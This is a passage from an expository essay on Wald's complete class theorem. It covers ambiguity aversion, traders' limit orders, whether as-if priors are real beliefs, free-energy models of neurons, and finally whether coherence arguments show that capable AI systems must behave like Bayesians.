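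Defenders of ambiguity aversion have a deeper objection to Raiffa's coin. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, point out that the hedge works only if one imagines that the ball is drawn before the coin is tossed. If the coin is tossed first, the agent then faces a bet at unknown odds, on green after heads or on yellow after tails, so the ambiguity remains.

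An agent that looks only at the worst case prefers the coin toss if the ball comes first and white if the coin does. With the ball first, the coin toss has a risk of 0.5 for either colour, so its worst case is 0.5. With the coin first, the worst case is a loss of 1 after heads and also after tails, which averages to 1. White has a worst case of 0.51 in either order. A Bayesian gets the same answer both ways, because the order of two averages makes no difference. Monet and Vergopoulos consider the two orders equally plausible and find it hard to think of a general argument for either.

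This reply depends on rejecting the definition of risk, which averages over the agent's lottery within each state before comparing states. The reply is consistent, and the theorem can't refute it because it uses that definition. But an agent that bets on white accepts a 49% chance of winning when it could have had a 50% chance whatever the mix of balls in the urn. Someone who finds dominance compelling in other cases needs a reason to abandon it here, and the order in which two independent events happen looks like a weak reason.

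The order doesn't seem to explain what most people do, either. In the experiment with the bags, the die roll sometimes came before the subjects' choices and sometimes after the chip draw. In the first case 29% of subjects picked the known bag twice, and in the second 25% did, a difference that could easily be chance. A smaller follow-up in the working paper *Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2021) varied when the experimenter filled the unknown bag and found no clear sign that subjects tossed a coin in their heads.

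Kuzmics and colleagues tested whether people still bet on white once they understand the argument. Some subjects watched two short videos. One explained that the coin toss wins half the time whichever colour is drawn, and the other that the chance of winning is unknown once the coin has landed. Some could have the experimenter toss the coin for them after drawing the balls, which solved the problem of commitment.

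| Share betting on white | Plain description | After both videos |
|---|---|---|
| No coin option | 45% | 58% |
| Coin option | 37% | 23% |

Kuzmics and colleagues take this as evidence that ambiguity aversion is a considered preference, because people bet on white more often when no available option dominated it and less often when one did. The evidence is only suggestive. Each group had about 50 to 60 people, the rise from 45% to 58% could be due to chance, and the team decided to compare 58% with 23% only after seeing the data. The 23% who still bet on white when offered the coin fit neither Bayesianism nor the standard models of ambiguity aversion.

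Some choices may come from gaps in people's preferences rather than a dislike of ambiguity. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) reports an experiment in which choices that conflicted with expected utility often also conflicted with flexible models in which the agent can rank every pair of options.

### Traders and limit orders

Economists have used ambiguity aversion to explain why people trade less than Bayesian models predict. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) gives a simple case. An asset will turn out to be worth either −1 or 1, and a trader who cares only about average profit can buy or sell up to one unit. A Bayesian who gives the high value a probability of $\beta$ expects the asset to be worth $2\beta - 1$, so he buys below that price and sells above it. A maxmin trader whose probabilities for the high value run from 1/4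 to 3/4 buys only below −0.5, sells only above 0.5, and does nothing at prices in between. James Dow and Sérgio Werlang proposed this inaction in 1992 as a reason many people stay out of the stock market. In *Trading Ambiguity*, Mukerji, Ozsoylev and Tallon (2023) used differences in ambiguity aversion between investors to account for several other patterns in markets.

These explanations assume that the trader already knows the price. Real traders can also place *limit orders*, instructions given in advance to buy or sell only at certain prices. Greinecker and Kuzmics showed that limit orders remove the difference between the two kinds of trader. To put numbers on their example, suppose the price is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1 and carries no information about the asset's value. A trader could place an order that does nothing between −0.5 and 0.5, or one that buys at every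 price below 0 and sells at every price above 0.

The second order buys an extra unit when the price is between −0.5 and 0, which happens a quarter of the time at an average price of −0.25. It sells an extra unit when the price is between 0 and 0.5, also a quarter of the time, at an average price of 0.25. The extra purchases and sales are equally frequent, so the asset's value cancels out. The second order therefore earns an extra average profit of 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.125, whether the asset ends up worth −1 or 1. This means that doing nothing in the middle range is dominated by a plan that involves no coin, because the uncertain price provides the randomness that a coin would.

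Their general theorem also covers traders who are unsure how prices relate to values. It requires either that no single price has a positive probability or that the trader doesn't seek risk. Under either condition, every limit order that an ambiguity-averse trader would choose is also the best order for some Bayesian with the same attitude to risk. This Bayesian need not have extreme opinions, because if the trader starts with a set of priors, the Bayesian's prior can be a weighted average of them or a limit of such averages.

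The result depends on commitment. If the price turns out to be −0.2, the maxmin trader in the example would like to cancel the order, and might even pay not to learn the price beforehand. In some models, ambiguity-averse agents always carry out their original plans, so they trade like Bayesians even without limit orders, as long as they planned before they knew the price. But a trader who faces a single known price without having had a chance to plan can still refuse to trade where a Bayesian with the same attitude to risk would trade.

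Even then, an observer has to know what the trader thinks prices reveal. Greinecker and Kuzmics describe a trader who waits to see each price, assumes the worst about the asset's value at that price, and never trades at prices between −1 and 1. A Bayesian who believes that the price always equals the asset's expected value has no reason to trade either.

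## Is the prior in the theorem a belief that the agent holds?

An ambiguity-averse trader may place the same limit orders as some Bayesian without sharing that Bayesian's opinion of the asset. "The agent has a prior" can mean any of the following:

- *As-if prior:* the agent chooses as someone with that prior would.
- *Held prior:* the agent really regards the states as that probable.
- *Computed prior:* the agent stores those probabilities, updates them on evidence and uses them to work out which action has the lowest expected loss.

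In the machine example, a relay that cuts the power whenever the test reads "fail" behaves like a Bayesian whose prior for "broken" is between 0.2 and 0.8, but it has no beliefs about the machine. A foreman who thinks there is a 30% chance that the machine is broken might follow the same rule because it is in the manual. He holds a prior but doesn't calculate with it. A program that stores the number 0.3 and applies Bayes's theorem to each reading does calculate with its prior. All three run and stop the machine on the same occasions. Wald's theorem applies to the relay as much as to the program, so it shows only that an agent behaves as if it had a prior.

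An agent's choices don't single out one prior, even if we see every choice. This is a problem even for someone who thinks that beliefs are nothing more than dispositions to choose, because on that view an as-if prior is a belief only if the agent's choices single it out.

### Trading probability against loss

Suppose every loss in the broken state is four times as large as before. Following the test now has risks of 0.2 if the machine is fine and 0.8 if it is broken. Always running has risks of 0 and 4, and always stopping still has risks of 1 and 0. If $q$ is the prior for "broken", following the test is at least as good as always running when

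$$0.2(1-q) + 0.8q \le 4q, \quad\text{or}\quad q \ge \tfrac{1}{17},$$

and at least as good as always stopping when $q \le 1/2$. With the original losses, the range was 1/5 to 4/5. An observer who doesn't know how bad the agent considers a broken machine's mistakes can't exclude any prior strictly between 0 and 1, because some multiplier fits each of them.

The same exchange works for any number of states. Multiply the losses in each state $s$ by a positive number $k(s)$, and divide the prior probability of $s$ by the same number:

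$$\sum_s \frac{\pi(s)}{k(s)}\, k(s)\,R(s,\delta) = \sum_s \pi(s)\,R(s,\delta).$$

The new weights have to be rescaled to add up to 1, which multiplies every plan's average risk by the same constant. This doesn't change how the plans rank, so observing more choices between them would still reveal only the product of probability and scale. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) gives an example in which an agent's choices seem to express 90% confidence in a state that the agent actually thinks is 10% likely. This would happen if extra utility counted 81 times as much in that state as elsewhere, because multiplying the agent's actual odds of 1 to 9 by 81 gives 9 to 1.

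Savage's theorem does yield a unique probability, but it does so by comparing bets with the same prize and assuming that the prize is equally valuable in every state. Carlsmith gives a case where this assumption fails. Suppose you have just eaten a sandwich that was probably poisoned. You might still prefer a bet that wins you an ice cream if the sandwich was normal to one that wins you an ice cream if it was poisoned, because the ice cream is more valuable to you if you survive.

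Savage's postulates require the agent's preferences among prizes to be the same in every state, but this doesn't guarantee that a prize has the same value in every state. As *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) points out, it shows only that the agent can be described with utilities that don't vary between states. That description may still be incorrect. *The shape of incomplete preferences* calls the usual assumption that utilities don't vary "ultimately arbitrary and untestable", at least from preferences alone.

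Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane made the point by asking which outcomes count as constant. Suppose a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 150 yen, and an agent is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first case and winning one in the second. If a dollar has the same value to the agent in both cases, the agent thinks them equally likely. But the agent must also be indifferent between winning 100 yen in the first case and 150 yen in the second. If a yen has the same value in both, the agent gives the first case a probability of 0.6. The preferences are the same either way, so we can't tell from them which currency has constant value. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* describes the result of simply dropping the assumption of constant value as "extreme underdetermination" of both probability and utility.

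Asking the agent for its probability helps only if it has no reason to misreport. Suppose its probability for "broken" is 0.2, and it receives a squared-error penalty for its forecast $p$, but each unit of penalty matters four times as much to it if the machine is broken. It minimises $0.2 \times 4(1-p)^2 + 0.8p^2$ by reporting $p = 0.5$. A scoring rule that is proper for agents whose utilities don't depend on the state therefore elicits the product of belief and scale from this agent. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) starts from the same difficulty, that beliefs can't be identified from ordinary choices alone.

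The ambiguity is harmless for many purposes. An insurer that only wants to predict which policies a customer will buy can use any of the equivalent descriptions, as *Belief identification by proxy* says of its insurance example. But the ambiguity matters for the argument about rationality, because that argument's conclusion is supposed to be about probabilities.

### Weights as concern

One response is to stop calling the weights probabilities. A commenter on *Complete Class* suggests that they might be a "caring measure", that is, how much the agent cares about what happens in each state. An agent that behaves as if "broken" had a prior of 1/5 may think the machine equally likely to be fine or broken, but care a quarter as much about mistakes made when it is broken. Similarly, someone with no dependants may refuse to pay a dollar for life insurance even though they know they will die, because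 they don't care about the payout.

We cannot separate an agent's concern from its belief by watching it learn from evidence. After a "fail", the agent multiplies the weight on "broken" by four relative to the weight on "fine". This update is correct whether the starting weight was a probability or a probability multiplied by a degree of concern. Choices that change the state would help. For example, how much the agent would pay to have a broken machine repaired, and how this depends on what it then plans to do, is some evidence of how much it cares about each state. But the theorem excludes such choices by assuming that the agent's plans don't affect which state is true.

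Another commenter on *Complete Class* goes further and drops probabilities altogether, leaving agents with only a utility function over complete descriptions of what happens in every possible world. The example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss decides whether Beauty wakes once or twice, with no memory of an earlier waking. Philosophers disagree about the probability she should give to heads when she wakes. On this view, different utility functions lead to different answers, and there is no further question to settle.

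If the weights express concern, the theorem shows that an undominated agent trades off results in different states at consistent rates. Harsanyi's theorem gives a similar result for trade-offs between people, and its weights aren't beliefs. Consistent trade-offs are still a condition on rational choice, but evidence can't show that a degree of concern is badly founded, as it can for a belief. An agent that cared only about the world in which gods reward eye-stabbing would not be mistaken about the facts.

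### Choices made some other way

Taylor raised a different objection in the comments on *Complete Class*. The theorem shows that one can rationalise any undominated choice as the best one for some set of weights, but not that the agent used weights to generate the choice. Her example was Nash bargaining, which picks the option with the largest product of the parties' gains.

Suppose Alice and Bob can divide $10 if they agree on a split, get nothing otherwise, and each count a dollar as one unit of utility. If Alice gets $a$ dollars, the product of their utilities is $a(10-a)$, which is largest at an even split. That split maximises a weighted sum of their utilities only if the weights are equal, and then every other split gives the same sum. Now suppose that a dollar is worth four units to Bob. The product becomes $4a(10-a)$, which is still largest at $5 each, but the weights that make this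 split maximise the sum are now 0.8 for Alice and 0.2 for Bob. Someone who was really maximising a sum with equal weights would instead give Bob all the money.

The minimax agent does the same with states, because its apparent prior changes with the stakes. In both cases, one can find the weights only after the procedure has produced an answer, and those weights don't help predict the next one.

One commenter agreed with Taylor and wondered what alternative to Bayesian decision theory her analogy would suggest. Another explained that weighted sums can reach every Pareto optimal outcome after all, with added tie-breaking rules and a lottery among the resulting options. This shows that weights can generate any such outcome, but not that any particular agent used them.

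### Acting on the beliefs one has

An agent can also hold one prior and act as if it had another. In Carlsmith's example, a farmer gets one unit of utility from each apple and none from carrots. On a normal farm, planting apples yields ten apples and planting carrots yields ten carrots. On a weird farm, planting apples yields five carrots and planting carrots yields five apples.

| Plan | Apples if normal | Apples if weird | Average if 99% sure of "normal" |
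|---|---|---|---|
| Plant apples | 10 | 0 | 9.9 |
| Plant carrots | 0 | 5 | 0.05 |

A farmer who is 99% sure that the farm is normal but plants carrots gives up nearly ten apples on average. But nothing dominates planting carrots, because no other plan does as well on the weird farm. Planting carrots is the Bayes rule for someone who thinks the farm is at least two-thirds likely to be weird. The prior that the theorem supplies is therefore different from the farmer's own. Carlsmith also asks why agents who only have to pretend to have a probability distribution shouldn't pretend to have one that gives some states zero probability.

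The result changes if the 99% is a known chance, for example if the farmer knows that a lottery assigned the farm from a pool with 99 normal farms for every weird one. The type of farm is then part of the randomness within a single state, so planting apples averages 9.9, planting carrots averages 0.05, and apples dominate carrots. People who reject dominated options must therefore act on chances that Wald would have included in the risk, but they need not act on their own opinions. We can derive the advice "minimise expected loss by your own probabilities" from the theorem only if we add that advice as a premise, and it was most of what the argument was supposed to establish.

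### Exchanging costs for beliefs

Neuroscientists have used the theorem to describe brains, where researchers can look for a prior inside the agent as well as in its behaviour. Much of this work belongs to the *free-energy principle* of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which says that organisms perceive and act so as to avoid surprising observations. The surprise of an observation $o$ is $-\ln P(o)$, where $P$ is the organism's *generative model*, a probability model of how hidden states $s$ produce observations. Surprise is often hard to compute, so the theory replaces it with *variational free energy*, an upper bound:

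$$F = E_Q\big[\ln Q(s) - \ln P(o,s)\big] = D\big(Q(s)\,\|\,P(s \mid o)\big) - \ln P(o).$$

$Q$ is the organism's current estimate of the hidden states, and $D$ measures how far it is from the exact posterior given by Bayes's theorem. $D$ is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. Lowering $F$ by changing $Q$ therefore brings the estimate closer to the posterior. Lowering $F$ by acting, which Friston calls *active inference*, produces observations that are probable under the model.

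Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, proposed replacing costs with prior beliefs. In one of their simulations, a car has to park partway up the side of a valley, but its engine is so weak that it must first climb the opposite slope to gain speed. They gave the model a prior belief that the car would end up parked there, instead of attaching a cost to every other position. Inference about how the car would get there then produced the driving. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* (Moutoussis, Fearon and colleagues, 2014) describes someone who would choose hot chocolate over Guinness three times out of four as having a "prior belief" of 0.75 in ending up with the chocolate.

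Friston and his co-authors relate this exchange to the complete class theorem. In their version, any admissible behaviour is optimal for at least one pair of a prior and a cost function, and they acknowledge that the pair need not be unique. But the theorem gives less than they need. Rescaling can shift a factor between the prior for a state and all the losses in that state, but it can't remove the differences in loss between actions within the state. If running and stopping the machine were equally bad in every state, every rule would be a Bayes rule for every prior. The theorem's prior also covers only states that the agent doesn't influence, while the car's prior is about where its own driving will take it.

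The proposal doesn't depend on the theorem, because Friston and colleagues also show directly that a suitable prior reproduces the actions of an optimal policy. But the proposal doesn't use "belief" in its usual sense. Someone lost in a desert has a strong prior, in the proposal's sense, for finding water, but may also think they are unlikely to find any.

### Neurons with priors in their thresholds

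Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022), in *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, cite the theorem for the broader claim that any neural network minimising a cost function performs Bayesian inference under some prior. The claim overlooks the difference between a cost and a loss in Wald's sense. Their cost depends on the network's inputs, activity and connections, while Wald's loss depends on the true state and the action. For example, a network whose cost was how often its output agreed with the machine's test would learn to contradict the test. It would minimise its cost, but following the test would dominate its rule under the original losses.

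They also note that the theorem doesn't say what the prior or the generative model is, and they derived their main result without it. They considered networks with a middle layer, whose neurons connect back to one another, and an output layer that chooses actions. The derivation has four steps:

1. Write down how each neuron's activity changes with its inputs. The activity settles at a value between 0 and 1, given by an S-shaped function of the weighted inputs plus a threshold term.
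2. Integrate this equation to find a cost function that the changing activity lowers.
3. Assume that the connections change so as to lower the same cost. This gives a form of *Hebbian* learning, in which connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. A chemical signal that arrives later can reverse the change if things went badly.
4. Compare the cost, term by term, with the free energy of a model in which hidden states are either on or off.

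The two expressions match, apart from a remainder that becomes negligible over time. Activity in the middle layer corresponds to posterior probabilities, connection strengths encode what the network has learned about how states produce observations, and part of each threshold is the logarithm of a prior.

Suppose a single neuron's activity represents the probability that the machine is broken, and its input is 1 for "fail" and 0 for "pass". If the connection has strength $\ln 16$ and the threshold term is $-\ln 4$, the activity is 0.8 after a "fail" and 0.2 after a "pass". These are the posterior probabilities of "broken" for a prior of 1/2. They are also the posteriors for a prior of 0.68 and a different test that fails half of all fine machines and about 94% of broken ones, so the neuron's responses alone don't determine its prior. Isomura and colleagues fix the prior in the third step,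 where the shared cost ties each threshold to the strengths of the neuron's connections and the remaining part of the threshold serves as the prior.

They tested the scheme on simulated mazes. The network received as input the 11-by-11 block of cells around it, chose among 256 sequences of four moves, and had 20,000 steps to get from the left edge to the right. At first it wandered and failed, but over 100 sessions it learned to reach the goal efficiently. Changing the thresholds acted like changing a prior. When the thresholds gave a total prior of about 35%, instead of an even 25%, to sequences starting with a move to the right, the network did better early on. Later it did worse, because it kept favouring the right even as it approached a wall. They could also recover the prior from the network's activity and use it to predict how the network would learn in new mazes. Since they had built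 the network to fit the theory, this tests their estimation method more than a theory of brains.

### Rat neurons in a dish

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, tried the method on living cells. They grew neurons from rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes and stimulated them through 32 of the electrodes. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random. Half of the stimulating electrodes copied the first source 75% of the time and the second source 25%, and the other half did the reverse. The task resembles picking out two voices in a noisy room. Over 100 sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to the first source and others to the second.

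The team then fitted their network model to the first ten sessions and predicted the rest. They compared the predicted connection strengths with those estimated from the later data. Across 30 experiments, the squared error was less than 4% of the total squared strength, which allows a typical error of up to about 20%. The model also predicted more than 80% of the neurons' responses in the last session. The second result is more informative because the team inferred the connections by fitting the same kind of model, rather than measuring them directly.

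They also used one drug to make the neurons fire more readily and another to make them fire less readily. Both impaired the learning. In the simulation, raising the prior for a source being on from 0.5 to 0.8, or lowering it to 0.2, had similar effects. This goes beyond an as-if prior, because they identified a physical quantity that should act like a prior and then changed it. But the drug groups were small, with six and seven experiments, and one could also predict without any reference to priors that neurons would learn poorly when they fire too much or too little.

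A 2025 review of research on cultured neurons, *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, calls this the most direct evidence yet that such cultures perform Bayesian inference. The evidence supports the network model, which made predictions that could have failed. But it can't favour the Bayesian description over the network equations, because the two are mathematically equivalent and predict the same data. Whether the neurons compute with a prior then depends on whether encoding the right quantities and updating them correctly is enough to count as computing with them, and many neuroscientists would say it is.

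Later work has extended the theory further than the experiments. Isomura (2024), in *Triple equivalence for the emergence of biological intelligence*, argues that the same networks can implement Turing machines, and treats natural selection as a Bayesian choice between models. *Brain-like variational inference* (2025) takes a less favourable view of free energy as a guide to discovery, saying that researchers usually find methods that work by experiment and only afterwards recognise them as cases of minimising free energy. This is close to Taylor's complaint about rationalising.

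### When any behaviour fits some prior

Any behaviour is optimal for some combination of priors and utilities, a problem that Moutoussis and colleagues, including Friston, call "the embarrassment of Bayesian riches". They wanted to explain psychiatric symptoms, so it mattered to them whether a patient reasons well from unusual beliefs or reasons badly. They think drug-induced psychosis and dementia probably involve faulty inference. Under a method that can always find a suitable prior, these patients would count as reasoning perfectly.

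The theorem provides a prior that makes a behaviour optimal only if the behaviour is admissible. With the original states and losses, no prior makes it optimal to go against the machine's test. In the psychiatric literature, Chamberlin (2023), in *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy*, takes the theorem to suggest that "for any behavior, there is a prior belief" that makes it optimal. One can make this claim true by choosing new losses or adding a state in which the test is wired backwards, but it then holds for every patient and every symptom, so it can't be evidence about any of them.

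The therapy doesn't depend on the theorem. Therapist and client look for an unconscious assumption, often from childhood, that makes the symptom seem necessary. Chamberlin cites reports that finding it ended the symptom in more than half of a sample of clients. Such reports could support the therapy if a comparison group did worse. But they would be weak evidence about whether the client had held the assumption all along or had put together a convincing story with the therapist, a risk Chamberlin discusses.

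One can test a claim about someone's prior by estimating it in one situation and checking whether it fits their choices in another. Suppose an operator sometimes has the original test, which is right 80% of the time, and sometimes a weaker one that is right 60% of the time. Following the weaker test is a Bayes rule only for priors between 0.4 and 0.6. An operator who follows the weaker test but always runs the machine when the better one is available would need a prior of at least 0.4 in the first case and at most 0.2 in the second, so no single prior fits both. This combination is also dominated. Its total risks are 0.4 if the machine is fine and 1.4 if it is broken, while following the better test and always running the machine when only the weaker one is available gives 0.2 and 1.2. The combination remains dominated if the losses in either state are rescaled, as long as the scale is the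 same for both tests. An experiment can therefore rule out every fixed prior without first separating priors from losses.

People do not always pass tests of this kind. *Are we really Bayesian?* (2024) notes that behaviour in many perceptual tasks is close to the Bayesian optimum, but reports that people transfer what they have learned less well than an ideal Bayesian would. The brain may use simpler approximations that look Bayesian in familiar conditions.

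Another approach is to compare models that predict different things. Moutoussis and colleagues describe a study of placebo pain relief. Researchers gave people painful stimuli, then a sham treatment while secretly switching to harmless stimuli, and then painful stimuli again. For people who didn't respond to the placebo, the best model of their pain ratings combined earlier ratings with current sensations. For those who did respond, a model that left out the sensations fitted better. The same model could have fitted both groups best, so the comparison was informative. But it doesn't show whether the responders had an extremely confident prior or had stopped updating properly, and the same question arises for an agent that always estimates 3.

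The newest work on Isomura's networks also compares models, but both are Bayesian. People who put on prism glasses that shift what they see miss when they reach for things, correct themselves within about ten tries, and miss again when they take the glasses off. *Transferring active inference to newly encountered prism-shifted environments* (Yoshihara and Isomura, 2026) simulates this with a network that switches between stored policies and one that relearns a single policy from scratch. The switching network adapted after about five trials and, as people do, made new errors when the simulated glasses came off. The relearning network learned slowly and showed no such after-effect, so human behaviour is evidence for switching over relearning. But each network performs Bayesian inference under its own generative model, so neither result could have counted against the Bayesian description.

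## Does the theorem show that capable AI must act like a Bayesian?

Neuroscientists can compare a Bayesian model with a brain that already exists. Some people who worry about advanced AI have instead used the complete class theorem to predict how systems more capable than any we have will behave. Their argument has four steps:

1. If a policy is not a Bayes rule for any prior, some other available policy dominates it.
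2. A capable AI system will not keep following a dominated policy.
3. A capable AI system will therefore act as a Bayesian with some prior would.
4. It will therefore have stable beliefs and goals, which we can use to predict what it will do.

The finite theorem establishes the first claim, if we accept its assumptions about losses, averages, lotteries and states. The third claim follows from the first two. So the argument depends on the second claim, that capable systems abandon dominated policies, and on how much we can predict about a system from knowing only that it acts like some Bayesian.

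The people usually associated with the argument endorse different parts of it. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is the best-known statement. It introduces expected utility to readers who wonder why an advanced AI would care about academic mathematics, and argues that we can view an agent as having consistent probabilities and utilities if it isn't "shooting itself in the foot". Yudkowsky calls Wald's theorem "the real argument" for weighing outcomes by probabilities, though he says he can't reduce it to a simple demonstration. His conclusion about AI is more cautious than the fourth step. He guesses, for now, that a sufficiently advanced machine would look to us as if it had probabilities and utilities, "at least approximately" and barring special cases.

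In *Complete Class*, Demski calls the theorem the best justification for Bayesian decision theory and hopes that such arguments might help teach people to be more rational. This is advice about how to decide, not a prediction of which policies AI systems will end up with.

The forecast needs a reason why systems would come to follow the advice. Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) looks for one in the processes that produce agents, such as natural selection, machine learning and competition for profit. A selection theorem describes which kinds of agent such a process favours. Wentworth's main example is the claim that every undominated strategy is equivalent to maximising Bayesian expected utility. He expects selection to favour a strategy over any other that it dominates, "all else equal". He adds that neither the assumptions nor the conclusions of existing theorems quite fit real agents.

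### Finding the better policy

A system can determine that some policy dominates its own without identifying which one. Identifying it may take more computation than the system has available. Suppose a factory line has 50 parts, each fine or broken. The line then has about a quadrillion possible states, and if the parts affect one another in complicated ways, exact updating on a single alarm may mean adding up probabilities over all those states.

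Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but replies that we may not be able to see the remaining mistakes. If a powerful machine goes in circles because avoiding them is too hard to compute, humans won't notice the circles either, so it may still make sense for us to treat the machine as coherent.

This reply weakens the claim from "no policy dominates the system's policy" to "we can't name one that does". The weaker claim still supports some predictions. For example, a club player who can't find mistakes in a chess engine's play should expect to lose to it. But the player can't predict the engine's moves, and calling the engine a Bayesian with an unknown prior doesn't help predict them.

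One could instead add a penalty for thinking to the loss. Suppose the penalty for reading and processing the machine's test is 0.4. Following the test then has a total risk of 0.6 in each state. Tossing a coin has a risk of 0.5 in each, so it dominates following the test. Wald's theorem still applies if we treat programs as the policies and include the penalty for running them in the loss. The coin toss is a Bayes rule because it minimises average loss for a prior of 1/2, but it ignores the evidence and so involves no updating.

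The argument for updating relies on minimising expected loss separately after each observation. This is possible only if the agent can pair any action with any observation without incurring extra loss, which many systems can't do. For example, suppose a controller has a single setting, "run" or "stop", and can't respond to the test. If the prior for "broken" is 0.3, the better setting is "run". After a "fail", a Bayesian with the same prior would raise the probability of "broken" to about 0.63 and stop the machine. The controller has the best policy it can represent for that prior, but it still acts differently from a Bayesian who can use the test result.

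A restricted system may not be a Bayes rule even among its own options, because the proof needs lotteries to make the risk set convex. A neural network of fixed size may be able to store either of two complicated plans but not both, so it can't randomize between them. Averaging the weights of the two networks doesn't generally produce one that behaves like a lottery over the plans. The network might then choose something like Demski's safe action, which no Bayesian would choose but which no single alternative dominates.

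Training can also miss a better policy that the network could represent. It usually changes the weights in small steps, and it can stall where every small change makes the results worse, even if a very different set of weights would do better in every state.

A comment on *Complete Class* raises another possibility, that agents shouldn't always accept an improvement. Suppose someone splitting $10 offers an agent $1, and both get nothing if the agent refuses. Accepting is better for both of them, but an agent known to accept such offers will keep getting them. This is a fair objection to accepting each improvement in isolation, but a weaker objection to the theorem, because the offers depend on the agent's policy. If the states describe how other people respond to each policy, refusing unfair offers need not be dominated.

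### What training rewards

Suppose training presents state $s$ with frequency $p(s)$ and rewards a low average loss. It then pushes the system towards policies that make

$$\sum_s p(s)\,R(s,\delta)$$

as small as possible. This is the Bayes risk, with the training frequencies as the prior. A system that reached the minimum would be a Bayes rule for that prior by definition, and we wouldn't need Wald's theorem to know it. So where training works perfectly, the theorem adds little, and it would be more useful if it told us something about states that training leaves out.

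Suppose a system is trained only on fine machines, using the test that never reads "fail" on a fine machine. It sees only "pass", so "always run" and "follow the test" both have zero loss. Following the test dominates always running, but training puts no pressure on the system to prefer it. If broken machines arrive later, a system that learned to always run will be wrong about every one, while a system that learned to follow the test will be wrong 20% of the time.

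Rare states produce little pressure for the same reason. If one training case in 10,000 is a broken machine, following the test improves the average loss by only 0.00008. A small increase in loss elsewhere, such as from slightly worse performance on fine machines, could outweigh that improvement. Wentworth's argument therefore depends heavily on the condition "all else equal".

Pressure toward coherence can also come from sources other than training. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) lists three ways incoherence can lead to change: an agent may notice it and reform itself, its makers may correct it, or it may lose out to more coherent competitors. In one example, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday. Even if the AI has consistent preferences about balls on Tuesdays, you have a reason to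 change it, because the two of you together could have done better.

These pressures can affect behavior in states that never came up in training, if somebody thinks of those states or they occur after deployment. But Grace says we don't know how strong the pressures are. Hundreds of thousands of years of evolution and culture haven't made humans coherent. She doesn't treat this as decisive evidence about AI, because engineers have built computers that do in a short time what took humans far longer to learn, and because some apparent incoherence, such as hypocrisy, may have been useful to our ancestors.

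### Is the theorem about a limit?

A defender can accept all of this and say that the theorem describes where systems are heading. A review of *Selection Theorems* compares such theorems to results on the speed of algorithms. Any method that sorts a list of $n$ items by comparing pairs needs at least $\log_2(n!)$ comparisons in the worst case, whatever the hardware or programming language. For ten items, that means at least 22 comparisons. The reviewer hopes for theorems about agents that likewise hold regardless of the details of their design, and expects properties selected in the limit to become more robust as systems scale up.

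The finite proof extends to policies that are only close to undominated. Suppose no available policy beats the system's policy by more than $\varepsilon$ in every state. Fitting a hyperplane as before gives a prior under which the system's average risk is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, so the system approaches a Bayes rule in this sense as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. In the machine example, following the test beats a coin toss by 0.3 in both states, and under a prior of 1/2 the coin toss is exactly 0.3 worse than the best policy.

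A low average loss does not guarantee Bayesian behaviour in every situation. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a system can take the worst possible action after observations with a total probability of 1%, act optimally otherwise, and still have an average loss within 0.01 of the lowest possible. People who want to predict advanced AI are often most interested in unusual situations, where a near-optimal average loss is compatible with any action.

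More capability doesn't necessarily bring a system closer to the limit either, because it gives the system more policies to choose from as well as improving its choice among them. Tossing a coin is undominated for a system that can't read the test, but becomes dominated once the system can read it. A system that gains abilities faster than it learns to use them may therefore end up with more dominated habits. The complete class theorem gives no rate at which better systems approach a Bayes rule, whereas the sorting result gives a number for every length of list.

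### What an unspecified prior predicts

Suppose that a capable system does act like a Bayesian with some prior. In the original machine problem, it then won't go against the test, but it may always run the machine, always stop it, or follow the test. If the states include every computable environment, Leike and Hutter's result means we can't infer anything about how it will act.

Wald's theorem also leaves the system's goals open, because it takes the losses as given. Yudkowsky stresses that such theorems don't imply anything about what to value. In one of his examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is worse than not trading if she likes apples. A commenter pointed out that if an apple were worth −2 to her and an orange −7, every trade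 would be an improvement. We can't call her trades a mistake unless we know that she wants fruit.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah generalised this objection. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, because we can always choose a function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. For example, a robot that lies on the ground twitching perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to those exact twitches. So we can't conclude that an AI will pursue anything we would recognise as a goal just because it maximises expected utility.

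Grace replies that a pressure towards coherence can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. She also argues that being able to rationalise an agent's behaviour doesn't make the agent coherent. She imagines an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The assistant could want that exact sequence of purchases. But if it only wants a good membership and a low price, it has a reason to change by its own standards, because it is now paying $6 for less than it had at $5.

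Grace guesses that such changes usually make an agent more goal-directed, because an agent that works for something one day and against it the next has less effect on the world than one that is consistent. This is plausible for agents that already have something like preferences. She agrees that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a system that has only tendencies to behave in certain ways.

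More specific predictions need assumptions that don't come from dominance. Suppose we know an operator's losses and that its prior stays the same from one test to another. If it follows a weak test, we can predict that it will also follow a better one, as in the earlier example with two tests. Without the assumption of a fixed prior, the prediction fails. The minimax agent, for example, acts on a different apparent prior when the stakes change.

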